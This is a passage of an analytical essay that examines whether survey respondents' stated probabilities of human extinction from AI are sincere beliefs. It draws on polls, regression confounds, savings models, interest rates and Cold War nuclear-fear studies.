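The 2018 Mechanical Turk study, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, also asked participants how much the government should prioritise preventing human extinction, from 0 to 10 (the number one priority). The median answer was 6.2, compared with 2.5 for how much the government prioritises it now. People who gave higher chances of extinction tended to want prevention to be a higher priority, but the correlation was weak. It was 0.19 for extinction within 50 years and 0.18 for 100 and 500 years, so the estimates accounted for 3% to 4% of the variation in the priority people wanted.

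Unstable answers would make the observed correlation of 0.18 weaker than the underlying one. Suppose people's estimates would correlate at 0.45 with their own estimates a few weeks later, and their priority answers at 0.6. Dividing 0.18 by √(0.45 × 0.6) then gives a corrected correlation of 0.35, which is moderate. Dislike of AI can't explain much of this correlation, because the question was about extinction from any cause, but general gloominess might. One reader of the study also suspected that people would want more priority for almost any issue a survey mentioned.

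Rethink Priorities asked specifically about AI in April 2023. It estimated that 51% of US adults supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it, and that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while 21% did not. It then used regression to estimate how support varied with a given answer about AI, controlling for people's other answers about AI and for age, sex, party and several other characteristics.

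People who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were more supportive of a pause, even when they worried equally about AI and expected the same balance of good and harm from it. The link with support for regulation ran in the same direction but wasn't robust. The expected balance of good and harm predicted views on both policies, and people who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. Worry was also more closely related to this balance than to the expectation of extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that this may be because job losses are easier to imagine than extinction, or because the question about good and harm is a "catch-all" for how good or bad people think AI is. If it is a catch-all, the result for a pause is the best evidence so far that the extinction answers reflect something besides a general attitude.

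A survey of 1,099 US adults in 2023 found a stronger link, but it measured perceived risk from AI more broadly, not just extinction. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Justin Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) averaged people's agreement with four statements. One was "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and the others said that AI may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. Among people with similar politics, backgrounds and levels of trust in government, AI companies and AI itself, those who scored 1.6 points higher on the seven-point risk scale were typically about 0.8 points more supportive of slowing AI down and 1 point more supportive of bans on advanced AI.

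Trust in chatbots, robots and other AI is a reasonable measure of attitude, so this result also suggests that perceived risk matters separately from attitude. It doesn't show that the extinction item matters on its own. Answers to the four statements were closely related, partly because extinction would harm everyone. But people did distinguish between them, with average agreement of 3.9 for extinction and 5.1 for harm to future generations. The data are public, so anyone could test the extinction item while controlling for the other three.

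The question format may also have inflated the link, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Agreeing with any of the four risk statements indicated more alarm, and agreeing with any of the three statements about bans indicated more support, so these people would seem both frightened and keen on bans. The questions on slowing AI down included one worded the other way ("I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development"), and the link between this set and the risk statements was somewhat weaker. But this could equally be because banning AI smarter than humans is a more natural response to a fear of extinction than slowing AI down.

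A survey can discourage easy agreement by making people face trade-offs. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, and the proposals also differed in who would enforce the rules and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and the preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky. However, people can see AI as risky without thinking that it might cause extinction, so we can learn little from this result about their extinction estimates. Trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with support for regulation, which is weak evidence against the idea that people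 want rules mainly to punish the companies.

### How dislike could produce the link

Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people who dislike AI and 100 who like it. Of those who dislike it, 80% give a high chance of extinction and 80% support a pause. Among those who like it, both figures are 20%. Suppose also that, within each group, people who give a high chance are just as likely to support a pause as people who give a low one.

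| Support for a pause | People who give a high estimate | People who give a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike AI | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Like AI | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 68 of 100 (68%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

The bottom row, taken alone, shows that people who expect extinction are more than twice as likely to want a pause. But changing someone's estimate would not change whether they want one, because dislike of AI causes both answers. Party loyalty could also cause both, since people may adopt both an estimate and a policy from the politicians they follow.

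Comparing people who feel alike about AI, as the first two rows do, corrects for this only as well as the survey measures the feeling. Suppose its question about AI puts a fifth of each group in the wrong row. Among the 100 people recorded as disliking AI, support for a pause would then be 76% for those with high estimates and 50% for those with low ones. Among the other 100, it would be 50% and 24%. Holding the measured attitude fixed therefore shrinks the gap only from 36 points to 26, even though the estimate has no effect on support in this example. The results from Rethink Priorities and from Bullock and colleagues could both partly reflect dislike of AI that the surveys did not measure, and there is no way to tell how much from either survey.

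Controlling for attitudes can also hide a real effect. Someone who concludes that AI may well kill everyone will probably come to dislike it and worry about it, and may want a pause for that reason. Comparing that person only with equally worried people leaves out the effect that the belief had by increasing worry. Rethink Priorities controlled for worry, so its weak result for regulation may understate how much people's estimates affect their support.

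People's views on policy may also affect their views on risk. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which used a survey that covered European Union rules, people who thought the current rules were not strict enough had a 59.8% chance of strongly fearing that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% for people who thought the rules were appropriate. Fear may make people want stricter rules, but people who already think the rules are weak also have a good reason to expect AI to get out of control. In the same study, people who strongly believed that AI spreads false information had a 55.8% chance of strongly fearing a loss of control. False information doesn't make AI harder to control, so a general distrust of AI seems the more likely explanation for that link.

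### Finer comparisons

If people base their views on their estimates of extinction risk, support for a pause should rise with those estimates. But the same pattern could appear if people who dislike AI more both give higher estimates and want a pause more. To better distinguish these explanations, researchers could first ask people how likely extinction would have to be for them to support a pause, then ask for their estimates some weeks later. Suppose two people dislike AI equally and both estimate a 20% chance of extinction. If they base their views on their estimates, the one who set a threshold of 10% should support a pause and the one who set a threshold of 30% should not. If both support it, their estimates have little influence on their views.

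Comparing support for different policies also helps show whether people's estimates express beliefs or attitudes. Dislike of AI should raise support for almost anything that inconveniences AI companies, including labels on AI-generated pictures and payments to artists. A belief that AI may cause extinction should raise support for a ban on superhuman AI more than support for labels. Rethink Priorities found a robust link between people's estimates and support for a pause but none for regulation, which loosely fits this pattern. This is weak evidence, because a regulator that could keep dangerous systems off the market might also reduce the risk of extinction.

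Some groups' answers don't fit the idea that dislike of AI raises both estimates of the risk and support for regulation. Roniger, who tested ways of telling Americans about the risk, noted that Republicans perceived more risk than others but supported regulating AI less. They may have believed in the danger and distrusted the government to deal with it. Consistent with this, Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of slowing AI down and banning advanced systems. In Rethink Priorities' poll, women were more sceptical than men that AI would surpass human intelligence, yet more of them wanted a pause. Views on policy therefore depend on more than one feeling about AI, though this doesn't prove that the extinction estimates are sincere.

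### Moving the estimate and watching the policy view

A researcher can learn more by giving people information that changes their estimates, then checking whether their views on policy change too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an attempt to do this at Harvard in March 2026. The audience heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the same survey before and after the event.

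| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

Of the 35 people whose estimates changed, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. The event affected newcomers most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments beforehand, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. People who treat the talk as evidence should react roughly this way, since the arguments were new to some and familiar to others, but newcomers might also be easier to frighten.

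The averages for risk and priority both rose, but the changes may have occurred in different people. The paper compares changes in people's estimates with changes in their confidence, which tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.29), but not with changes in their view of priority. That second comparison would have had little change to measure, because about 65 of the 89 already agreed strongly and could not give a higher answer, and the number who agreed strongly rose by only about 11. People can also agree that something should be a priority without supporting a particular law.

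The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed after an hour's talk about something else. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the paper, accept that people may have felt pressure to report more risk after hearing a speaker argue that the risk was high. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes an earlier study of the American and Dutch public with the same basic design, in which everyone answered questions before and after seeing the same material.

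Random assignment solves only part of the problem. In Roniger's experiment with 1,200 Americans, those who read about the risk in a fearful tone came to perceive the most risk. A hopeful tone raised support for regulation more, apparently because it persuaded readers that regulation could work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Roniger wrote the articles and acknowledges that they differed in more than their emotional tone. But even if they had differed only in tone, fear could have raised both readers' estimates of the risk and their support for a pause, without the estimates affecting that support.

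A better treatment would be a dull fact. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that the median AI researcher in a large survey put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%, and give the other half an unrelated statistic. The 5% figure would give people who had said 1% a reason to raise their estimates and people who had said 30% a reason to lower them. If support for a pause then rose among those who had said 1% and fell among those who had said 30%, compared with people who gave the same answers but read the unrelated statistic, it would be hard to attribute the changes to mood. The comparison is essential because people who give extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again, whatever they have read.

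### Expecting extinction and ranking other issues higher

In the 2026 poll by the magazine The Argument that Jain described, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought this but did not name AI as a top issue.

| Share of all voters | AI is a top-two issue | AI isn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
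| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the people who called extinction likely named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Because of rounding, the true figures could be as far apart as 11% and 3%, or the order could be reversed. On these numbers, knowing that a voter expects AI to end humanity would barely help a campaign predict whether she considers it a leading issue.

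The poll's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because this table doesn't distinguish a voter who would rank AI third from one who never thinks about it. A comparison with nuclear war would help. Many Americans tell pollsters that nuclear weapons could wipe out humanity, and few people doubt that the weapons are dangerous. If just as few of those Americans name nuclear weapons as a top issue, a low ranking is poor evidence of disbelief.

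Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. He and his colleagues point out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) offers a similar explanation. In a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing in their own lives to connect with extinction. This is plausible, but extinction would also be a weak theme if most people didn't believe in it.

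Some voters may instead believe in the danger but think nothing can be done about it. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may worry more about losing a job than about extinction because they feel they have some control over it. Suppose a man thinks AI has a 60% chance of ending humanity whatever governments do. A woman thinks the chance is 30% without strict rules and 2% with them, and she is 90% sure that the rules will come. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. That is less than a tenth of his, but she has an excellent reason to support the rules and he has none. In a survey of people like them, higher estimates would go with less support even if everyone answered sincerely.

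Support for a rule should therefore depend on how much people think it would change the risk, which a single estimate doesn't show. The Harvard survey collected one of the two estimates needed by asking people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". A pollster could collect the other by asking people to assume that governments enforce a particular rule, such as a ban on training systems smarter than people. If the gap between the two estimates predicted support for that rule much better than support for picture labels, among people who feel alike about AI, that would be good evidence that people were using their numbers as probabilities.

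## Whether people act as their stated probabilities imply

Most of the extinction probabilities people give would not visibly change how a sincere believer behaves. A common argument against taking these estimates literally assumes that they would. It holds that people who really thought AI might kill everyone would not keep paying into pensions, training for long careers and having children, so those who do can't mean what they tell pollsters.

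### How much a sincere believer should change

Extinction risk affects saving much as impatience does, because people may not be alive to spend what they save. Economists describe impatience with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a person marks down future benefits. If someone gives a probability *P* of extinction within *T* years and spreads it evenly over those years, the risk adds −ln(1 − *P*) ÷ *T* to her discount rate. For a 5% risk over the 74 years to 2100, that is 0.07 percentage points a year.

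Suppose a woman of 35 earns £40,000 a year until she is 65 and will live to 85 if humanity does. For simplicity, assume that she earns no interest, gets no state pension, has no reason other than extinction risk to prefer spending sooner, and values every 1% rise in her spending equally. If she sees no risk of extinction, she spreads her £1.2 million of earnings evenly over 50 years, spending £24,000 a year and saving £16,000 a year while she works. If she sees a risk, her best plan is to make each year's spending proportional to the chance that humanity survives to that year.

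| Her estimate of extinction | Added to her yearly discount rate | What she saves in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 0 | £16,000 |
| 5% by 2100 | 0.07 points | £15,600 |
| 15% by 2100 | 0.2 points | £14,700 |
| 26% by 2100 | 0.4 points | £13,500 |
| 10% within ten years, none afterwards | 1.1 points for ten years | £13,700 |
| 50% within ten years, none afterwards | 6.9 points for ten years | Nothing, and she borrows £3,700 |

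If she puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15%, the median in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll, she saves about £110 a month less. People's savings differ by far more than that because of rent, children and pay rises, so nobody could infer her estimate from her bank statements. She might well have a child too, since by her estimate a baby born now has an 85% chance of reaching 2100 without an extinction. But if she puts the chance at 50% within ten years, she should stop saving for retirement altogether.

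Suppose 60% of people who expect no extinction save for retirement, and 57% of people who sincerely believe in a 15% risk would do so. Learning that someone who states a 15% risk is saving then lowers the odds that he believes it by a factor of only 1.05. If just 20% of people who sincerely believe in a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would still save, learning that someone who states that probability is saving lowers the odds that he believes it by a factor of three.

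A person who expects powerful AI may even have a reason to save more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world in which AI takes over people's work and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Someone who gives extinction a 15% chance, and thinks a world like this is likely otherwise, could sensibly save more while she still has a wage.

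### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

During the Cold War, Americans gave much higher probabilities of a catastrophe than most people now give for AI. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that at the end of 1983, 52% told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, reports that people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor.

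If the woman in the example thought she had a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear war over the next 40 years, she would save about £9,800 a year instead of £16,000. If a large part of the population cut their saving by that much, the fall ought to be detectable.

The economist Joel Slemrod tested whether fear of nuclear war affects saving. His 1986 paper, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added measures of how threatened the public felt to a standard equation for the American saving rate. He and the political scientist Bruce Russett later used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 to compare individuals. People who reported more fear about the likelihood of nuclear war were less likely to be saving at all, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The link held after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics,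 and Russett and Slemrod describe it as broadly consistent with patterns over time and between countries.

This is some evidence that people meant their answers, because saving moved in the direction that a belief in war implies. But "fear about the likelihood" mixes a feeling with a probability, so we can't tell from the result which of the two went with saving less. The effect was also smaller than the stated probabilities imply. Anyone who put the probability of a world war within ten years at 50%, and expected to die in it, should have given up on retirement saving. Half the country gave that probability in 1983, yet Americans plainly went on saving for retirement.

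### Expecting a shorter life

People do respond when the death they expect is their own. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, collect several studies of this. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. (The same draft says that Americans who feared nuclear war saved more, which reverses Russett and Slemrod's finding. The correct version suits its argument better.)

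Smaller differences in expectation also go with differences in how people act. *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019) found that young Americans underestimate their chances of survival. In a standard model of lifetime saving, young people with these beliefs saved 26% less than they would have with accurate ones. An earlier draft by Heimer and colleagues describes the underlying survey of nearly 5,000 people, in which those with larger errors were more likely to save nothing. This link was at least as strong as the one between saving and financial literacy. *Youth Subjective Life Expectancy and Early Labor Market Choices* (Finamor, 2024) found that people in Chile aged 18 to 26 who expected to live one standard deviation longer had 12% to 15% more pension wealth 15 years later, largely because they had worked more in formal jobs.

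The young Americans underestimated their chance of surviving the next few years by as much as 7 percentage points. A 15% risk of extinction by 2100 lowers a person's chance of surviving the next five years by only about 1 point, so ordinary pessimism about car crashes and illness would hide an effect that small, even in a large survey.

People may also not connect the fate of humanity with their own. Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026), in *Longevity Beliefs and Retirement Planning*, asked 1,000 working-age people in northern Italy how long people of their age and sex in their area would live. They then gave a random half the official figure. This changed neither how long people expected to live themselves nor when they planned to retire, even among those whose first guess had been very inaccurate. The correlation between people's beliefs about similar people and about themselves was only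 0.09, while the 262 academics who forecast the results had expected 0.63. Although 21% thought similar people would die before 80, only 1% expected to do so themselves.

Experiments have had mixed results. Mitchell reports that information about longevity changed people's survival estimates and made them more interested in saving, though stating an interest doesn't commit anyone to saving. If the Italian result holds more widely, a man could sincerely think that humanity has a 30% chance of dying out by 2060 and still plan for his own old age as if that risk didn't apply to him. A pollster could check this by also asking him how likely he is to be alive in 2060. A coherent answer would be at most 70%. If he says 90%, he hasn't applied his estimate for humanity to the expectations he uses for planning, so his pension contributions can't show whether he sincerely holds that estimate.

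### What interest rates can show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply the same reasoning to whole economies. If investors expected AI to kill everyone, they would see less point in saving, and borrowers would have to offer more to attract their money. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich, they would also save less, because they would need the money less later on. Both expectations should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule,

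*r* = *ρ* + *g* ÷ *σ*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is the discount rate (including any risk of extinction), *g* is the growth of consumption and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. In the original version of the argument, published in January 2023, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong. The puzzle was still there in March 2026, when Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet visible in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

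The argument can test extinction beliefs only when the risk is near and large. If investors thought there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, real rates should be about 7 percentage points higher, an obvious increase. A 15% risk by 2100 would add only 0.2 points. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields on some long-term US government bonds moved by half that amount around the average release of a major AI model.

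Long-term yields also moved in the opposite direction from what a growing fear of extinction would predict. Across 30 AI release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, they fell and stayed lower for about six weeks, mainly around the releases that brought forward forecasts of general AI. In a simple model, this implies that the average release cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or limitless plenty, by 0.098 percentage points. That is more than the 0.07 points a year that a 5% extinction risk by 2100 would add. It is hard to believe that a single release reassured investors that much, and Andrews and Farboodi offer other explanations, including lower expected growth and safer government finances.

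In a later model by Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If a boom can lower rates, it could hide any rise caused by fear of extinction. Bond prices also depend mostly on people and institutions with a great deal of money, so they would be weak evidence about a national sample even if the theory were settled.

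### Why a believer might do nothing

People who expect a disaster might save less, but they could also try to prevent it. Fiske sums up how people responded to the threat of nuclear war: "Most people do nothing." They didn't write to politicians, join groups, give money or sign petitions, although 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons.

People can sincerely believe the probabilities they state and still do nothing to reduce the risk. Suppose a million people each give up a year of evenings to a campaign, and together they cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each has improved her own chance of survival by one in 100 million, roughly as much as driving a mile to a meeting reduces it. Someone who cares only about herself and her family should therefore stay at home, whether she puts the risk at 2% or 60%. She should take part if she cares equally about all eight billion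 people alive, because her share of the campaign saves 80 lives on average. Her decision therefore depends on how much she cares about strangers and whether she thinks campaigns work, as well as on her estimate of the risk.

The nuclear studies fit this account, because activists and survivalists each did what they thought would help. Antinuclear activists stood out for thinking often about nuclear war and believing that citizens could prevent it, but studies disagreed about whether they considered it more likely than other people did. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought that war was likely and could not be prevented, but that they could survive it.

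People's behavior can also change without a change in the probability they state. In November 1983, American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath. People thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks and called antinuclear groups, mostly for information. Yet study after study found essentially no change in how likely they thought a nuclear war was.

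Voting is an even weaker test. A candidate who wants to restrain AI also has policies on taxes and abortion, so voters who say extinction is likely may rank other issues higher because the candidates differ more on them. One vote almost never decides an election, so someone who merely hates AI companies can vote to express that. Donations cost more than votes, but people give to socialize, to help their reputation or because a friend asked, and they hold back if they think a charity will waste the money.

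### Sincere beliefs that do not guide action

Two writers on belief go further and argue that people can sincerely hold a belief that has little connection to how they act, even when they could do something useful.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier discusses the rumour that associates of Hillary Clinton were abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Many Americans said they believed it. One man went there with a rifle to free the children. Others left the restaurant a one-star review, which is not how people usually respond to child abuse. Mercier calls beliefs like theirs reflective. People hold such beliefs sincerely and will argue for them, but the beliefs don't affect everyday decisions the way a belief about an oncoming car does.

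The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen makes a similar distinction in *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023). On his account, a factual belief guides a person's behavior in every setting and changes in response to evidence, whether or not she wants it to. A religious credence guides her behavior mainly in certain settings, such as worship, and helps mark her as a member of a group. Similarly, a child at play may serve a mud pie seriously but not eat it.

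Someone might tell a pollster that "AI will probably kill us all", defend the claim online and perhaps carry it on a placard, but never think of it when arranging a mortgage. Ramsey, who measured belief by readiness to act, would hardly call this a belief. The person's answer would still be about how likely extinction is, so it would not be just an attitude. But it would also show whose side they are on, much as an attitude would.

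The pizzeria is a much better case for this theory than extinction is. Anyone who thought children were captive in a basement could easily have phoned the police, with a good chance of success. Someone who fears extinction from AI has no comparably easy and effective option, and a 15% probability gives her little reason to change her pension. Harold Camping's followers, who turned down $500 because they expected the world to end before they received it, also show that a religious belief about the end of the world can govern ordinary decisions about money.

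Researchers could test for the difference directly by putting the same extinction question into a survey about politics for half their sample and into a retirement-planning questionnaire for the other half. People who hold a factual belief should give about the same number in both, while people whose credence is tied to political settings should give a lower one in the retirement questionnaire. The sampling theory also predicts a gap, since questions about pensions bring to mind a future in which people grow old. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show both halves the same short list of reasons for and against expecting extinction just before they answer. If the gap came only from what people recalled, the list should shrink it.
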